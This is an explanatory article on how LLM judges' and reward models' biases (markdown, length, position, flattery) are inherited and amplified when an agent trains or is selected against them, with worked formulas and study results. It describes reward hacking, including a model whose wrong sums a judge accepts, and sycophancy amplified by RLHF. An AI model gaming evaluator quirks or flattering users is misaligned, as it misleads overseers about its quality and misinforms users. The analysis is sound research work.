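# How an evaluator's biases grow when an agent adapts to its feedback

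## Evaluators, agents and the loop between them

An evaluator is anything that scores or compares an AI system's outputs. Developers use evaluators both to rank systems and to change them. To change a system, the evaluator scores what it produces, and the system shifts towards whatever scored well. Evaluators usually have a slight preference unrelated to quality, such as for longer answers or bulleted lists. A system that keeps adjusting to such an evaluator can pick up this preference, which can come to dominate the system's behaviour over many rounds. Researchers have studied this under several names, including reward hacking, reward overoptimisation and evaluator preference collapse.

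Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, built a simple version of this loop using school mathematics. A small language model writes eight solutions to each word problem. A second language model, the judge, reads each problem and solution and answers Yes or No to whether the final answer is correct. It never sees the answer key. The score is how strongly the judge leans towards Yes. A training step then makes solutions that scored above their group's average more probable and the others less so. The updated model tackles new problems, and the cycle repeats 150 to 250 times while the judge stays fixed.

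In one problem, the small model had to find how many pictures three people drew in total. Randy drew 5, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. After 57 training steps, the model correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then wrote that 5 + 8 + 28 = 31, when the sum is 41. The judge, a model several times larger, scored the solution 0.82 out of 1, high enough to count as an acceptance. Such mistaken acceptances accumulate over a run. In one pairing of model and judge, the judge accepted 57% of answers on a separate test set before training and 91% after 150 steps, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%.

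The small model here is the agent. Researchers also call it the policy, and describe it by the probability that it produces each possible output. The evaluator, or judge, is a prompted language model in this case, but it can also be a person or a model trained to predict people's choices. The target is what the evaluation ought to measure, which here is whether the answer is right. The arrangement is a closed loop because the verdicts change the agent and the evaluator then judges the changed agent's outputs.

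Wang could measure the target with an answer key, which served as the experiment's gold standard, the measure that stands for the target. Essays, summaries and advice have no answer key, and careful expert reading is slow and expensive, so developers use a cheaper score that agrees with the target most of the time. On outputs where the two disagree, an agent can raise its score without doing better on the target, which is called reward hacking. The term doesn't imply intent, and the small model had no plan to deceive anyone about Quincy's pictures.

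An evaluator bias is a systematic difference in score between outputs that are equally good by the target. For example, a judge is biased towards fluency if it accepts fluent wrong solutions more often than garbled ones, since both are equally bad by the answer key. A judge that errs at random has no bias in this sense, even if it errs often. Whether a preference counts as a bias depends on the target. A preference for bullet points is a bias if the target is factual accuracy, but it may not be if the target is usefulness to a reader in a hurry, because bullet points may make the output more useful to that reader.

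### Three ways an agent adapts

In the lightest form of adaptation, an agent changes only how often it uses each of a fixed set of strategies. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) studies an agent with eleven strategies, each a short instruction placed before the task. Each strategy has a weight, and every round the agent draws one in proportion to the weights and answers the task. A judge then compares the answer with one written under a standard "step by step" instruction. A win raises the strategy's weight and a loss lowers it, by default at half the rate. The underlying language model does not change.

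An agent can also adapt by revising its work in response to feedback. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one language model act as both author and judge of college application essays. Over five rounds, the judge commented on the essay and scored it from 1 to 10 against a rubric, and the author revised it in response. The model's parameters again stay fixed, so the adaptation exists only in the text of the conversation.

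Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, so its effects carry over to every later task. The usual method is reinforcement learning, and Wang's loop is an example. The agent produces outputs, the evaluator scores them, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

The scores often come from a reward model instead of a prompted judge. To make one, developers collect human choices between pairs of answers and train a model to score each answer so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer a person would pick. In the common Bradley–Terry form, an answer that scores d points higher than another has a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−d)) of being picked, so equal scores give an even chance and a lead of one point gives 73%. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) calls both reward models and prompted judges "preference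 models", since both stand in for human preferences.

Reinforcement learning usually comes with a brake. The developer keeps a copy of the agent as it was at the start, the reference policy, and charges the agent for departing from it. The measure of departure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two agents produce every output with the same probability and grows as the probabilities separate. Suppose an agent uses bullet points in half of its answers. Looking at that one habit alone, a move to 60% costs a divergence of 0.02, and a move to 90% costs 0.37. In the form that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse, training maximises

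average score − (1/β) × KL divergence from the reference policy.

Here β is the optimisation strength, though many papers use the same letter for its inverse. A large β weakens the penalty for departure and so pushes the agent harder towards high scores. Wang's runs had no such penalty.

Best-of-N applies similar pressure without training, so the agent's weights don't change. The agent drafts N outputs, the evaluator scores them, and only the highest-scoring one is used. The larger N is, the higher the selected output tends to score.

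### What judges favour when nothing adapts to them

Most research on judges does not study the loop. The standard method is to change one feature of an answer that should not matter and see whether the verdict changes. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) automated this by having a second model make the change, with instructions not to alter the answer's correctness. It lists twelve biases. Some concern the answer itself, such as its place in the order, its length, its emotional tone, or an invented book citation that lends it authority. Others come from what the judge is told about the answer, for instance that 90% of people prefer it or that it is a refined version of an earlier draft. The list also includes self-preference, which *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those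 of other models.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured the size of these biases in five judge models, in runs from April to June 2025. Soumik used 50 questions to build pairs of answers that a fair judge should call a tie. One kind of pair had the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple markup for headings, bullets and bold type. Another paired a short answer with a padded version that was on average 2.8 times as long but added no facts. A third showed the same answer twice. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the version with the feature being tested minus the share for the version without it, so it ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no overall preference.

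| Judge | Style (markdown over prose) | Style, maths questions | Style, creative writing | Verbosity (padded over short) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.25 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.40 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | 0.00 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.10 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.45 | −0.04 |

Position bias, on the pairs of identical answers, was at most 0.04 for every judge.

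If a judge with a style score of 0.76 never declared a tie, it picked markdown in 88% of cases, not 76%, and prose in the other 12%. With ties, other splits give the same score. The answers in each pair don't differ in quality, so the score measures the judge's preference between formats when nothing else separates the answers, not how large a difference in quality that preference could outweigh. The score is also an average over topics, which can obscure large differences between them. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, chose markdown every time on mathematics but had no preference on creative writing.

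The direction of verbosity bias varies between judges. Three judges favored padded answers, Claude Sonnet 4 mildly disfavored them, and GPT-4o was close to indifferent. Disfavoring padding is different from disfavoring length, since all five judges chose complete answers at least 88% of the time when Soumik paired them with versions cut to about 40% of their length.

The judges' preference for markdown would be justified if markdown were simply easier to read. Soumik and one other person chose between the versions on 30 of the pairs, and they picked markdown 57% of the time. GPT-4o picked it 53% of the time, and the other four judges ranged from 73% to 97%. The human sample is small, and the two people agreed with each other on barely more than half of the pairs, so the rates near 73% are weak evidence of bias. The 97% rate is stronger evidence. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a broader human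 sample, with three raters on each of 100 pairs for every feature they tested, and also found gaps between judges and people. Prompted judges preferred a flattering, agreeable answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people.

These numbers depend heavily on how the test is designed. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including all five of Soumik's and several models from early 2026. They measured position bias as the distance from an even split between first and second place, with a maximum of 0.5, and found values from 0.002 to 0.192. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which showed almost no position bias in Soumik's test, had the second-highest value at 0.125. The results probably differ because Soumik's position test used pairs of identical answers and allowed ties, so a judge could easily avoid favoring either position. On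 length, Norman and colleagues found less bias than Soumik did, with almost no correlation between length and verdict (below 0.011 for every judge). However, they used ordinary benchmark answers, while Soumik had deliberately isolated the effect of padding.

A judge can be consistent and still be biased. In Norman and colleagues' test, the two judges with the most position bias, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller Qwen 3 8B, gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again, with a test–retest reliability above 0.95. For an agent in a loop, such a judge matters more than an erratic one because the judge's errors keep pointing in the same direction.

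Position bias was one of the first faults researchers documented in LLM judges. In 2023, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reported strong position bias in every judge tested. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) still found it in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, where four judges compared summaries of news articles. The longer summary initially won 74% of the pairs that had a winner. When all summaries were held to the same length budget, that fell to 57%, and position became the main bias. With no option to call a tie, the judges reversed their choice in 24% to 53% of pairs when the two summaries swapped places, usually favouring whichever was next to the article. Zarei and colleagues interpret this as judges falling back on position when they find little difference between the candidates. One of the four judges, GPT-OSS-120b,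 had also written some of the summaries, but overall it did not favour its own more than the other judges did.

### From a measured bias to a loop

All of these figures describe a judge comparing pairs that a researcher built. In a loop, the agent supplies the outputs, and it does not hold everything else equal. Shapira and colleagues prove that whether training makes a behaviour more or less common depends on how the behaviour varies with the score across the starting agent's outputs. If an agent's markdown answers also tend to be its careless ones, a judge strongly biased toward markdown may still score them lower on average, and training would then make markdown rarer. If the agent never writes markdown, the same judge has no markdown answers to reward.

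Experiments support the claim that the effect depends on the agent. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization (2026)* describes training on multiple-choice problems with a reward that was correct on each example but confounded with the position of the answer. After this training, one small model chose option A 99% of the time, and its accuracy on problems with shuffled options was 26%, compared with 67% after training without the confound. Some larger models in the same family stayed accurate after the same training. Neither size alone nor accuracy before training predicted which models would come to rely on answer position.

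How far a judge's errors will grow is no easier to predict. Wang trained the same half-billion-parameter agent against two judges of similar size from different families, Llama and OLMo-2. Before training, given one right and one wrong answer, the Llama judge scored the right one higher 84% of the time and the OLMo-2 judge 83%. Wang then tracked how many more wrong answers each judge accepted as training went on, using a scale where 0 is the judge's starting error rate and 1 means it accepts every wrong answer. The Llama judge levelled off at 0.67 and the OLMo-2 judge at 0.85. Wang also fixed a rule in advance for predicting such outcomes from measurements made before training, and tested it on three new judges. The rule did no better than the simple measure of how often a judge scored right answers above wrong ones, though three judges are too few to settle much.

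A judge can also behave differently once it is inside the loop. In Pan and colleagues' essay experiment, GPT-3.5 was both author and judge, and its scores rose well above those of human readers. When the same model used the same rubric but saw each essay on its own, its scores stayed close to the human ones. Testing the judge only on isolated essays would therefore have revealed little of the problem.

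An agent may end up exploiting a different bias from the one a researcher measures. *Reward Bias Substitution (2026)* reports a training run that penalized length to counter a judge's preference for long answers. The answers got shorter, but the agent became overconfident instead. Its performance on multiple-choice questions held up, while its accuracy on free-form questions fell.

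## What counts as amplifying a bias

Suppose an agent uses bullet points in half of its answers before training and in 90% of them afterwards, and the judge that scored it favors bullet points. Training may have amplified the judge's bias, but the rise could also have other causes. The agent may have learned to use bullet points because they make its answers better. It may have only inherited the judge's preference, if the judge picks the answer with bullet points 90% of the time when the content is the same. Or the agent may have drifted by luck, because a habit that happens to win a few early rounds gets used more often and so has more chances to win again.

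A researcher can tell these apart by comparing the trained agent with something else.

| What happened | Compare the agent with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | An agent trained the same way on the gold standard | Both take up the behaviour to the same extent |
| Inheritance | The judge's own preference rate, on pairs of equal quality | The agent shows the behaviour about as often as the judge picks it |
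| Amplification | The starting agent | The share has risen, and it now exceeds both the judge's rate and the gold-trained agent's share |
| Chance | Agents trained on coin flips | They concentrate just as much, on different behaviours in different runs |

Amplification in the strict sense requires all four comparisons. The behaviour's share must rise from where it started and end above both the judge's preference rate and the gold-trained agent's share, by more than coin-flip runs vary. The comparison with the starting agent matters because an agent whose use of bullet points fell from 95% to 90% during training would still exceed a judge's preference rate of 60%.

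Shapira and colleagues use a looser sense, in which any rise above the starting agent's rate counts as amplification. This suits their subject because any rise in agreement with users' false beliefs is unwelcome. But an agent that goes from 10% to 40% under a judge with a rate of 60% has amplified the behaviour only in this looser sense. In the strict sense, it hasn't yet fully inherited the judge's preference.

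The distinction between inheriting and amplifying a bias predates language-model judges. *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) credits Zhao and colleagues with the first metric, in 2017, for how much models exaggerate the biases of their training data, but faults it for ignoring how common each group was to begin with. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) adds that a model with zero amplification can still be biased, because it may be exactly as biased as its data. Similarly, if a judge always picked markdown for mathematics, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in Soumik's test, an agent that came to write all its mathematics in markdown would have inherited the preference but could not amplify it, because the judge already picked markdown every time.

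### Measuring the comparisons

The judge's own rate is hard to measure. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that 14% of pairwise verdicts changed when the same judge ran again, and that rewording the prompt without changing its meaning altered the majority verdict in 25% of cases. It also warns that forcing a judge to choose creates false certainty when two answers are too close for the judge to tell apart. A rate of 100% may therefore reflect a tiny preference that the judge applies consistently. The baseline rate should come from repeated trials with the prompt that the judge uses in the loop.

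With more than two options, inheritance alone should lead an agent to use the judge's favourite less often than the judge's pairwise preference rate. Suppose a judge prefers one of Liu's eleven strategies to each of the other ten 60% of the time and is indifferent among those ten. The favourite then has odds of 1.5 to 1 against each rival, so its proportional share is 1.5/11.5, or 13%. An agent that used it 60% of the time would have greatly amplified the judge's bias.

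Liu (2026), in *Multimodal Evaluator Preference Collapse*, ran a version of the gold-standard comparison, measuring how unevenly the agent spread its weight over the strategies (the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean). The result was 1.46 with GPT-4o as judge, 0.25 with a correctness check and 0.72 with coin flips. These figures illustrate the comparison better than they measure the effect, for two reasons. First, the correctness check didn't change the weights when both answers were right or both were wrong, so its low figure partly reflects fewer updates. Second, the sizes are hard to reconcile with the procedure Liu describes. Liu reports that the step-by-step strategy held 48% of the weight after 16 rounds, but if all strategies start equal and each win adds 8%, even 16 straight wins would take a strategy only to about 26%.

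Coin flips are needed as a control because an agent can narrow its behaviour even when no preference pushes it to. In theory, a KL penalty prevents this. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that if training with the penalty converges, options with equal rewards keep the proportions they had in the starting agent. Actual training often doesn't work out this way. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents in several domains that settled on a few outcomes even though many others would have earned as much reward.

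### A 60% preference under different amounts of pressure

The Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in score into a probability of being picked, also works in reverse. If a judge picks A over B with probability p, the reward gap between them is

ln(p / (1 − p)).

For a judge that prefers A 60% of the time, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405.

The model assumes that only the difference between two scores matters and that preferences are transitive, meaning they fit a single order. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that both assumptions are violated in practice. If a judge picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, the two score gaps add up to 0.81, and the model predicts that A beats C 69% of the time. If the judge instead tends to pick C over A, no set of scores can fit its choices. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social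 Choice Perspectives* that a group of raters can produce such a cycle even when each rater is perfectly consistent. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that cycles become almost certain as the pool of raters grows.

When two options do fit the model, KL-penalised training multiplies the agent's odds of producing A by the judge's odds for A raised to the power β, where β is the optimisation strength. This is a special case of a general formula for how training reweights outputs. The judge's odds here are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so if the agent starts from an even split, its odds after training are 1.5 at β = 1, about 7.6 at β = 5 and about 3,325 at β = 20. The table gives the resulting share of A, along with the results for agents that start from other splits.

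| Starting share of A | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 46% | 87% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 60% | 88% | 98% | 99.97% |
| 90% | 93% | 98.6% | 99.8% | 99.997% |

The judge prefers A 60% of the time in every case. An agent that starts out using A half the time inherits this bias at β = 1 and amplifies it at every higher β. An agent that starts out using A 10% of the time uses it more than four times as often at β = 5, but still less than 60% of the time.

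A value of β means little without the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β. The Bradley–Terry model fixes the scale by tying score differences to preference rates. Scores from a prompted judge that marks essays from 1 to 10 aren't tied to preference rates in this way, so β = 1 could change the agent's behavior slightly or drastically.

Some of the exaggeration can happen before training starts. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers reduce several raters' choices on a pair to a single majority label and discard the split as noise. If five raters each independently prefer A with probability 0.6, the majority label favours A 68% of the time. A reward model fitted to those labels learns a gap of 0.77, nearly double the gap it would learn from the individual choices. An agent that matches this reward model exactly therefore amplifies the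 raters' preference, even though it only inherits the reward model's.

### Preference collapse

If the 60% and the 40% are people with different tastes, an agent that always answers A misrepresents them. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of a restaurant chain deciding between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The decision may turn on whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80, and a model that distorts the split would mislead the chain. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training on a reward model built from people's choices.)

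Xiao and colleagues call an agent "preference matching" if it gives each answer with probability proportional to e raised to the answer's score. With two answers, these probabilities equal the Bradley–Terry preference rates. Standard training does not generally produce such an agent, even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. In the table, only β = 1 with equal starting probabilities returns the original 60%, and a real language model never starts with equal probabilities for all possible answers. Replacing the KL divergence with related measures doesn't help, because the starting probabilities still affect the result.

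At the extreme, the minority answer almost disappears, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse. This can happen when training pushes the agent strongly towards higher reward. At β = 10 (0.1 in their notation, which is the inverse), an answer that the reward model prefers more than 70% of the time ends up with a probability above 99%. A lopsided reference policy can also cause collapse, since an answer that the starting agent never gives stays at zero however much people like it. Unlike strong training, a lopsided reference policy can keep the majority's favourite answer rare. If the starting agent gives A 1% of the time and people prefer A 60% of the time, training at β = 1 raises A only to 1.5%.

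Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from two language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, to see how lopsided real reference policies are. The models' relative probabilities for the two answers were often close to 0 or 1, while the reward models' preferences were much more evenly spread. Xiao and colleagues suspect that length is partly responsible, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (word fragments) and shrinks as the answer grows. These results are weaker evidence about habits than about individual texts. Any one long answer is extremely improbable, but an agent can write thousands of different answers with bullet points, and their combined probability is what matters for the habit.

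Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for variety, the entropy of the agent's answers, which is largest when all answers are equally likely. In the 60/40 example, an agent that gives A with probability p now maximises

0.405p − p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The slope of this expression is 0.405 − ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero when the odds p/(1 − p) equal 1.5. The best p is therefore 0.6, wherever the agent started. Xiao and colleagues found the entropy term by asking which penalties on an answer's own probability make the matching policy optimal. They showed that the entropy term is the only such penalty, apart from additions that don't affect the result.

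The method failed when applied directly to text. Almost all possible strings of tokens are gibberish, so a bonus for variety encourages the agent to produce gibberish. OPT-1.3B reached a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is, where lower usually means more natural) of 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard training. Xiao and colleagues therefore restricted the bonus to answers that are reasonably probable under the reference policy and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

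They tested this version after training reward models on a public dataset of human preferences. They measured the KL divergence between the agent's relative probabilities for two answers and the reward model's preference between them, where zero would be a perfect match. It fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, reductions of 29% and 41%, so most of the mismatch remained. The answers also more than doubled in average length, and their measured entropy fell even though the method rewards variety. Because the comparison is with the reward model's preference, the result doesn't establish that the agent matches people more closely.

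*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) splits the KL penalty into two weights, one for variety and one for staying near the reference policy. Setting the variety weight to 1 produces proportional representation, adjusted for what the reference policy favours, but performance was best at a setting between that and standard training. Nash learning from human feedback uses no scores and instead aims to train an agent whose answers people prefer to those of any rival. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) proves that this approach can't, in general, match people's preferences and can collapse to a single answer even when the Bradley–Terry model holds.

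### Cases that test the definition

A judge's preference for step-by-step answers may be justified. Suppose an agent chooses its style before it answers, and that step-by-step answers are correct 90% of the time and short ones 80%. Training on the answer key then gives step-by-step answers an average reward 0.1 higher. At β = 10, an agent that starts out using each style half the time ends up using step-by-step 73% of the time. If a judge scores correctness perfectly but adds another 0.1 for the step-by-step style, that share rises to 88%. The rise from 50% to 73% comes from the style's higher accuracy, and the remaining 15 points come from the judge's bias. At β = 50, both the agent trained on the answer key and the one trained on the judge use step-by-step more than 99% of the time, so researchers who want to measure the bias's effect have to compare the agents before their use of the style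 nears 100%.

Liu audited strategy-choosing agents by comparing each strategy's win rate with its accuracy. When DeepSeek-chat judged its own answers, the two differed by 0.31 on average, and Liu concluded that its preferences did not track correctness. The gap alone can't support that conclusion, because the agent was right about 93% of the time. If every strategy were 93% accurate, an unbiased judge would give each a win rate near 50%, and the gap would be about 0.43. Step-by-step was both the wordiest and the most heavily weighted of the six strategies Liu checked, so the judge may have been favoring length. Pairs in which both answers are correct would be a better test, because a preference for step-by-step could not then be a preference for accuracy.

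Where raters really split 60/40 on a matter of taste, neither answer is correct, and the gold standard is the split itself. An agent that gives A 60% of the time has both learned and inherited, and any further rise is amplification. It is doubtful that an agent can hold such a split. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions can state the right proportions but still fail to produce them over repeated answers, and traces the failure to that training. An agent that always answers A may therefore have done so before the judge scored it, which is another reason to test the starting agent.

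A bias can also grow without lowering performance on the target. If a judge slightly prefers one of two equally accurate phrasings, the agent can adopt it everywhere without losing accuracy. This still counts as amplification, though an accuracy score will never detect it. Because the target doesn't penalize the habit, only the KL penalty limits how far it goes. Halpern and colleagues note that annotators often have small, idiosyncratic preferences among near-identical answers, and that these preferences have little to do with the quality a reward model should capture. A preference for the familiar may be a larger example. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes part of the loss of variety after preference training to raters who favour typical-sounding text. This need not make any single answer worse, so the harm appears only if the target covers the whole collection of answers,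 as it would for someone who asks for twenty story ideas and gets the same one twenty times.

One might object that an agent which always gives the majority's favourite is doing its job. If 60% of people want A, always answering A satisfies 60% of them. An agent that matches the split, without knowing who is asking, satisfies only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. Halpern and colleagues describe a theoretical result that supports this objection. Under Bradley–Terry preferences with one comparison from each rater, Nash learning achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee for people's total welfare. When one answer beats every other by majority, Nash learning always gives that answer. The objection is even stronger if the minority is mistaken. *Diverse Preference Learning* notes that raters disagreed 37% of the time in the dataset it used, and that where the disagreement is random error, sharpening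 the preference works like a majority vote and removes noise.

The objection is sound for questions with a right answer, but Xiao and colleagues ask for preference matching only where the answer depends on opinion or taste. There, the case for always giving the majority's answer is weaker than the 60% suggests, because pairwise choices don't record how much people care. If most of the 60% would barely notice getting B while the other 40% strongly dislike A, always answering A could leave people worse off overall. The objection is even weaker when the preference is an evaluator bias. A and B are then equally good by the target, so answering A 100% of the time instead of 60% doesn't improve performance on it. A person's vote for A at least means that someone would be happier with A, but a language model may choose markdown 60% of the time even if no person prefers it.

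## How a small preference becomes a common behaviour

The figures for a judge with a 60% preference come from a general formula for how KL-penalised training changes an agent. Shapira and colleagues use this formula to explain sycophancy, a language model's tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they conflict with the facts or good judgement. The argument applies to any behaviour that a score favours, whether from a reward model or a prompted judge.

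### One round of training

Let base(y) be the probability that the reference policy gives answer y to a certain prompt, and r(y) the score of that answer. The policy that maximises average score minus the KL penalty is

π(y) = base(y) × exp(βr(y)) / Z.

Each answer's old probability is multiplied by exp(βr), a weight that grows exponentially with the answer's score r. The result is divided by Z, the average weight over the reference policy's answers, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. If one answer scores one point more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of 2.7 at β = 1 and 148 at β = 5.

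The policy π is the only one that maximizes the training objective. For any policy q, the objective equals (ln Z)/β minus 1/β times the KL divergence of q from π. The first term is the same for every q. The KL divergence is zero when q is π and positive otherwise, so any other policy has a lower objective.

A behaviour such as agreeing with the user is something many different answers have in common. Let g(y) be 1 for answers that have the behaviour and 0 for the rest, so that the average of g is the behaviour's share. Writing w for the weight exp(βr), the share after training is the average of g × w divided by the average of w, with both averages taken over the reference policy's answers. Subtracting the old share gives

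change in share = Cov(g, w) / Z.

The covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages. It is positive when answers with the behaviour tend to carry more weight than answers without it. The right-hand side depends only on the starting agent and the scores, so a developer could in principle calculate the change before training.

For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the covariance splits into simpler parts:

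change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Here p is the starting share, m₁ is the average weight of answers with the behaviour, and m₀ is the average weight of answers without it. Suppose an agent shows a behaviour 10% of the time, the behaviour adds 0.5 to an answer's score, and nothing else affects the score. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.5 means the judge prefers the answer with the behaviour 62% of the time. At β = 1, m₁ is 1.649, m₀ is 1 and Z is 1.065. The change is 0.09 × 0.649 / 1.065 = 0.055, so the behaviour's share rises from 10% to 15.5% in one round.

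The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the agent shows the behaviour half the time and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The same gap of 0.5 raises the behaviour's frequency from 50% to 62%, but from 1% to only 1.6%. Shapira and colleagues point out that training therefore has little sycophancy to amplify in a model that is sure of the facts whatever the user believes.

The formula applies to each prompt separately, so training can affect two agents differently even if they have the same average rate of agreement. If an agent agrees with users 10% of the time on every prompt, training raises that rate to 15.5%. An agent that always agrees on a tenth of the prompts and never on the others also averages 10%, but training doesn't change its behaviour because p(1 − p) is zero on every prompt.

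When β is small, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change in share is roughly

β × p(1 − p) × reward gap.

In the example, this gives a rise of 4.5 percentage points, while the exact rise is 5.5. So under weak optimisation, the direction of the change depends on the average scores of the two groups, not on the spread of scores within each group.

### When a few very high scores decide the outcome

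Under strong optimisation, the average can point the wrong way. Suppose plain answers always score 1. Flattering answers score 0, except for one in a hundred, which scores 5. Flattery then averages 0.05, a reward gap of −0.95, and weak optimisation makes it rarer. But at β = 2 the rare flattering answer has a weight of about 22,000, and a plain answer has a weight of 7.4. If the agent flatters 10% of the time at the start, the formula gives these shares:

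| β | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 7% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 3 | 99% |

Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible with an example in the opposite direction. In their example, the behaviour becomes more common under weak optimisation and less common under strong optimisation, because the rare high scores go to answers without the behaviour. A developer who measured only the average gap would get the direction of the long-run change wrong in both cases.

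The table assumes that training finds the best policy. A real agent can't learn from a high-scoring answer until it produces one. Here only one draft in a thousand is both flattering and high-scoring, so a short training run might never produce such a draft.

A judge that only accepts or rejects answers can't cause this reversal, because it gives no extreme scores. If it accepts a fraction a of the answers with the behaviour and a fraction b of those without it, m₁ − m₀ equals (a − b)(exp(β) − 1), which has the same sign at every β. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) examines whether the errors of imperfect checkers, such as unit tests, only slow learning or can reverse its outcome. By this formula, an accept-or-reject checker's errors lower the share of correct answers only if it accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. If it accepts right answers more often, its errors shrink the gap between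 the two acceptance rates and slow the improvement.

### Best-of-N

Best-of-N also reweights the agent's answers, but by rank. Let U(y) be the fraction of the agent's answers that score no higher than y. For y to come out on top, each of the other N − 1 drafts must score no higher, which has probability U(y) to the power N − 1. Since y could be any of the N drafts, selection multiplies its probability by N × U(y)^(N−1), if ties are ignored. The change in a behaviour's share is then

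N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)).

Shapira and colleagues note that this result is exact, whereas reinforcement learning only approximates its formula.

Suppose an agent writes 16 drafts and a judge picks one, always choosing a draft with a certain feature if there is one. If 10% of the agent's drafts have the feature, the chance that none of the 16 has it is 0.9^16, or about 19%. Best-of-16 selection therefore raises the feature's frequency from 10% of drafts to about 81% of chosen answers.

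Because only rank counts, the judge's preference could be tiny. A feature that adds 0.001 to otherwise equal scores gives the same 81% as one that adds 5. In practice, scores also vary for other reasons, so the feature changes which draft wins only when the top scores are close. If scores among drafts with the feature and among those without it each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the feature adds 0.5, best-of-16 raises the feature's frequency from 10% to only about 20%. A judge's tiny but consistent preferences are therefore most dangerous when the drafts are nearly equal in every other respect.

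Best-of-N also exploits rare high scores more slowly than the exponential formula does. In the flattery example, best-of-16 lowers the share of flattering answers from 10% to 1.6%, because 16 drafts rarely include one that scores 5. With a thousand drafts, the share is 63%.

### Ten rounds instead of one

Developers often train in several rounds, and the effect of repetition depends on which reference policy they use. If the reference stays fixed at the original agent, every round has the same objective and therefore the same best policy. The behaviour that started at 10% rises to 15.5% in the first round and is still at 15.5% after the tenth.

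If each round instead takes the latest agent as its reference, it multiplies the previous round's odds of the behaviour by exp(0.5), or about 1.65.

| Rounds | Reference fixed | Reference moves each round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 23% |
| 4 | 15.5% | 45% |
| 5 | 15.5% | 57.5% |
| 6 | 15.5% | 69% |
| 8 | 15.5% | 86% |
| 10 | 15.5% | 94% |

The judge stays the same throughout and prefers the behaviour 62% of the time. The agent shows the behaviour less often than that for the first five rounds and passes 62% in the sixth. The rise could count as amplification in the strict sense only from then on.

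*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) proves that, in general, K rounds with a moving reference end at the same policy as one round from the original agent with K times the optimisation strength. Ten rounds at β = 1 are therefore equivalent to one round at β = 10. In the example, each round changes the agent's use of the behaviour by a KL divergence of at most about 0.03. The divergence from the original agent, which no round's penalty measures, reaches 1.96 after ten rounds.

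Developers still have good reasons to move the reference, since real improvements compound in the same way as biases. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) treats the choice as a setting that controls how far the agent can move from its starting point. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares moving the reference each round with keeping it fixed and dividing the KL penalty by the round number. The two methods have the same best policy if every round converges, but in the experiments the moving reference did better than the shrinking penalty, which did better than a constant one. The paper attributes the moving reference's advantage to keeping the agent near outputs on which the reward model has already proved reliable.

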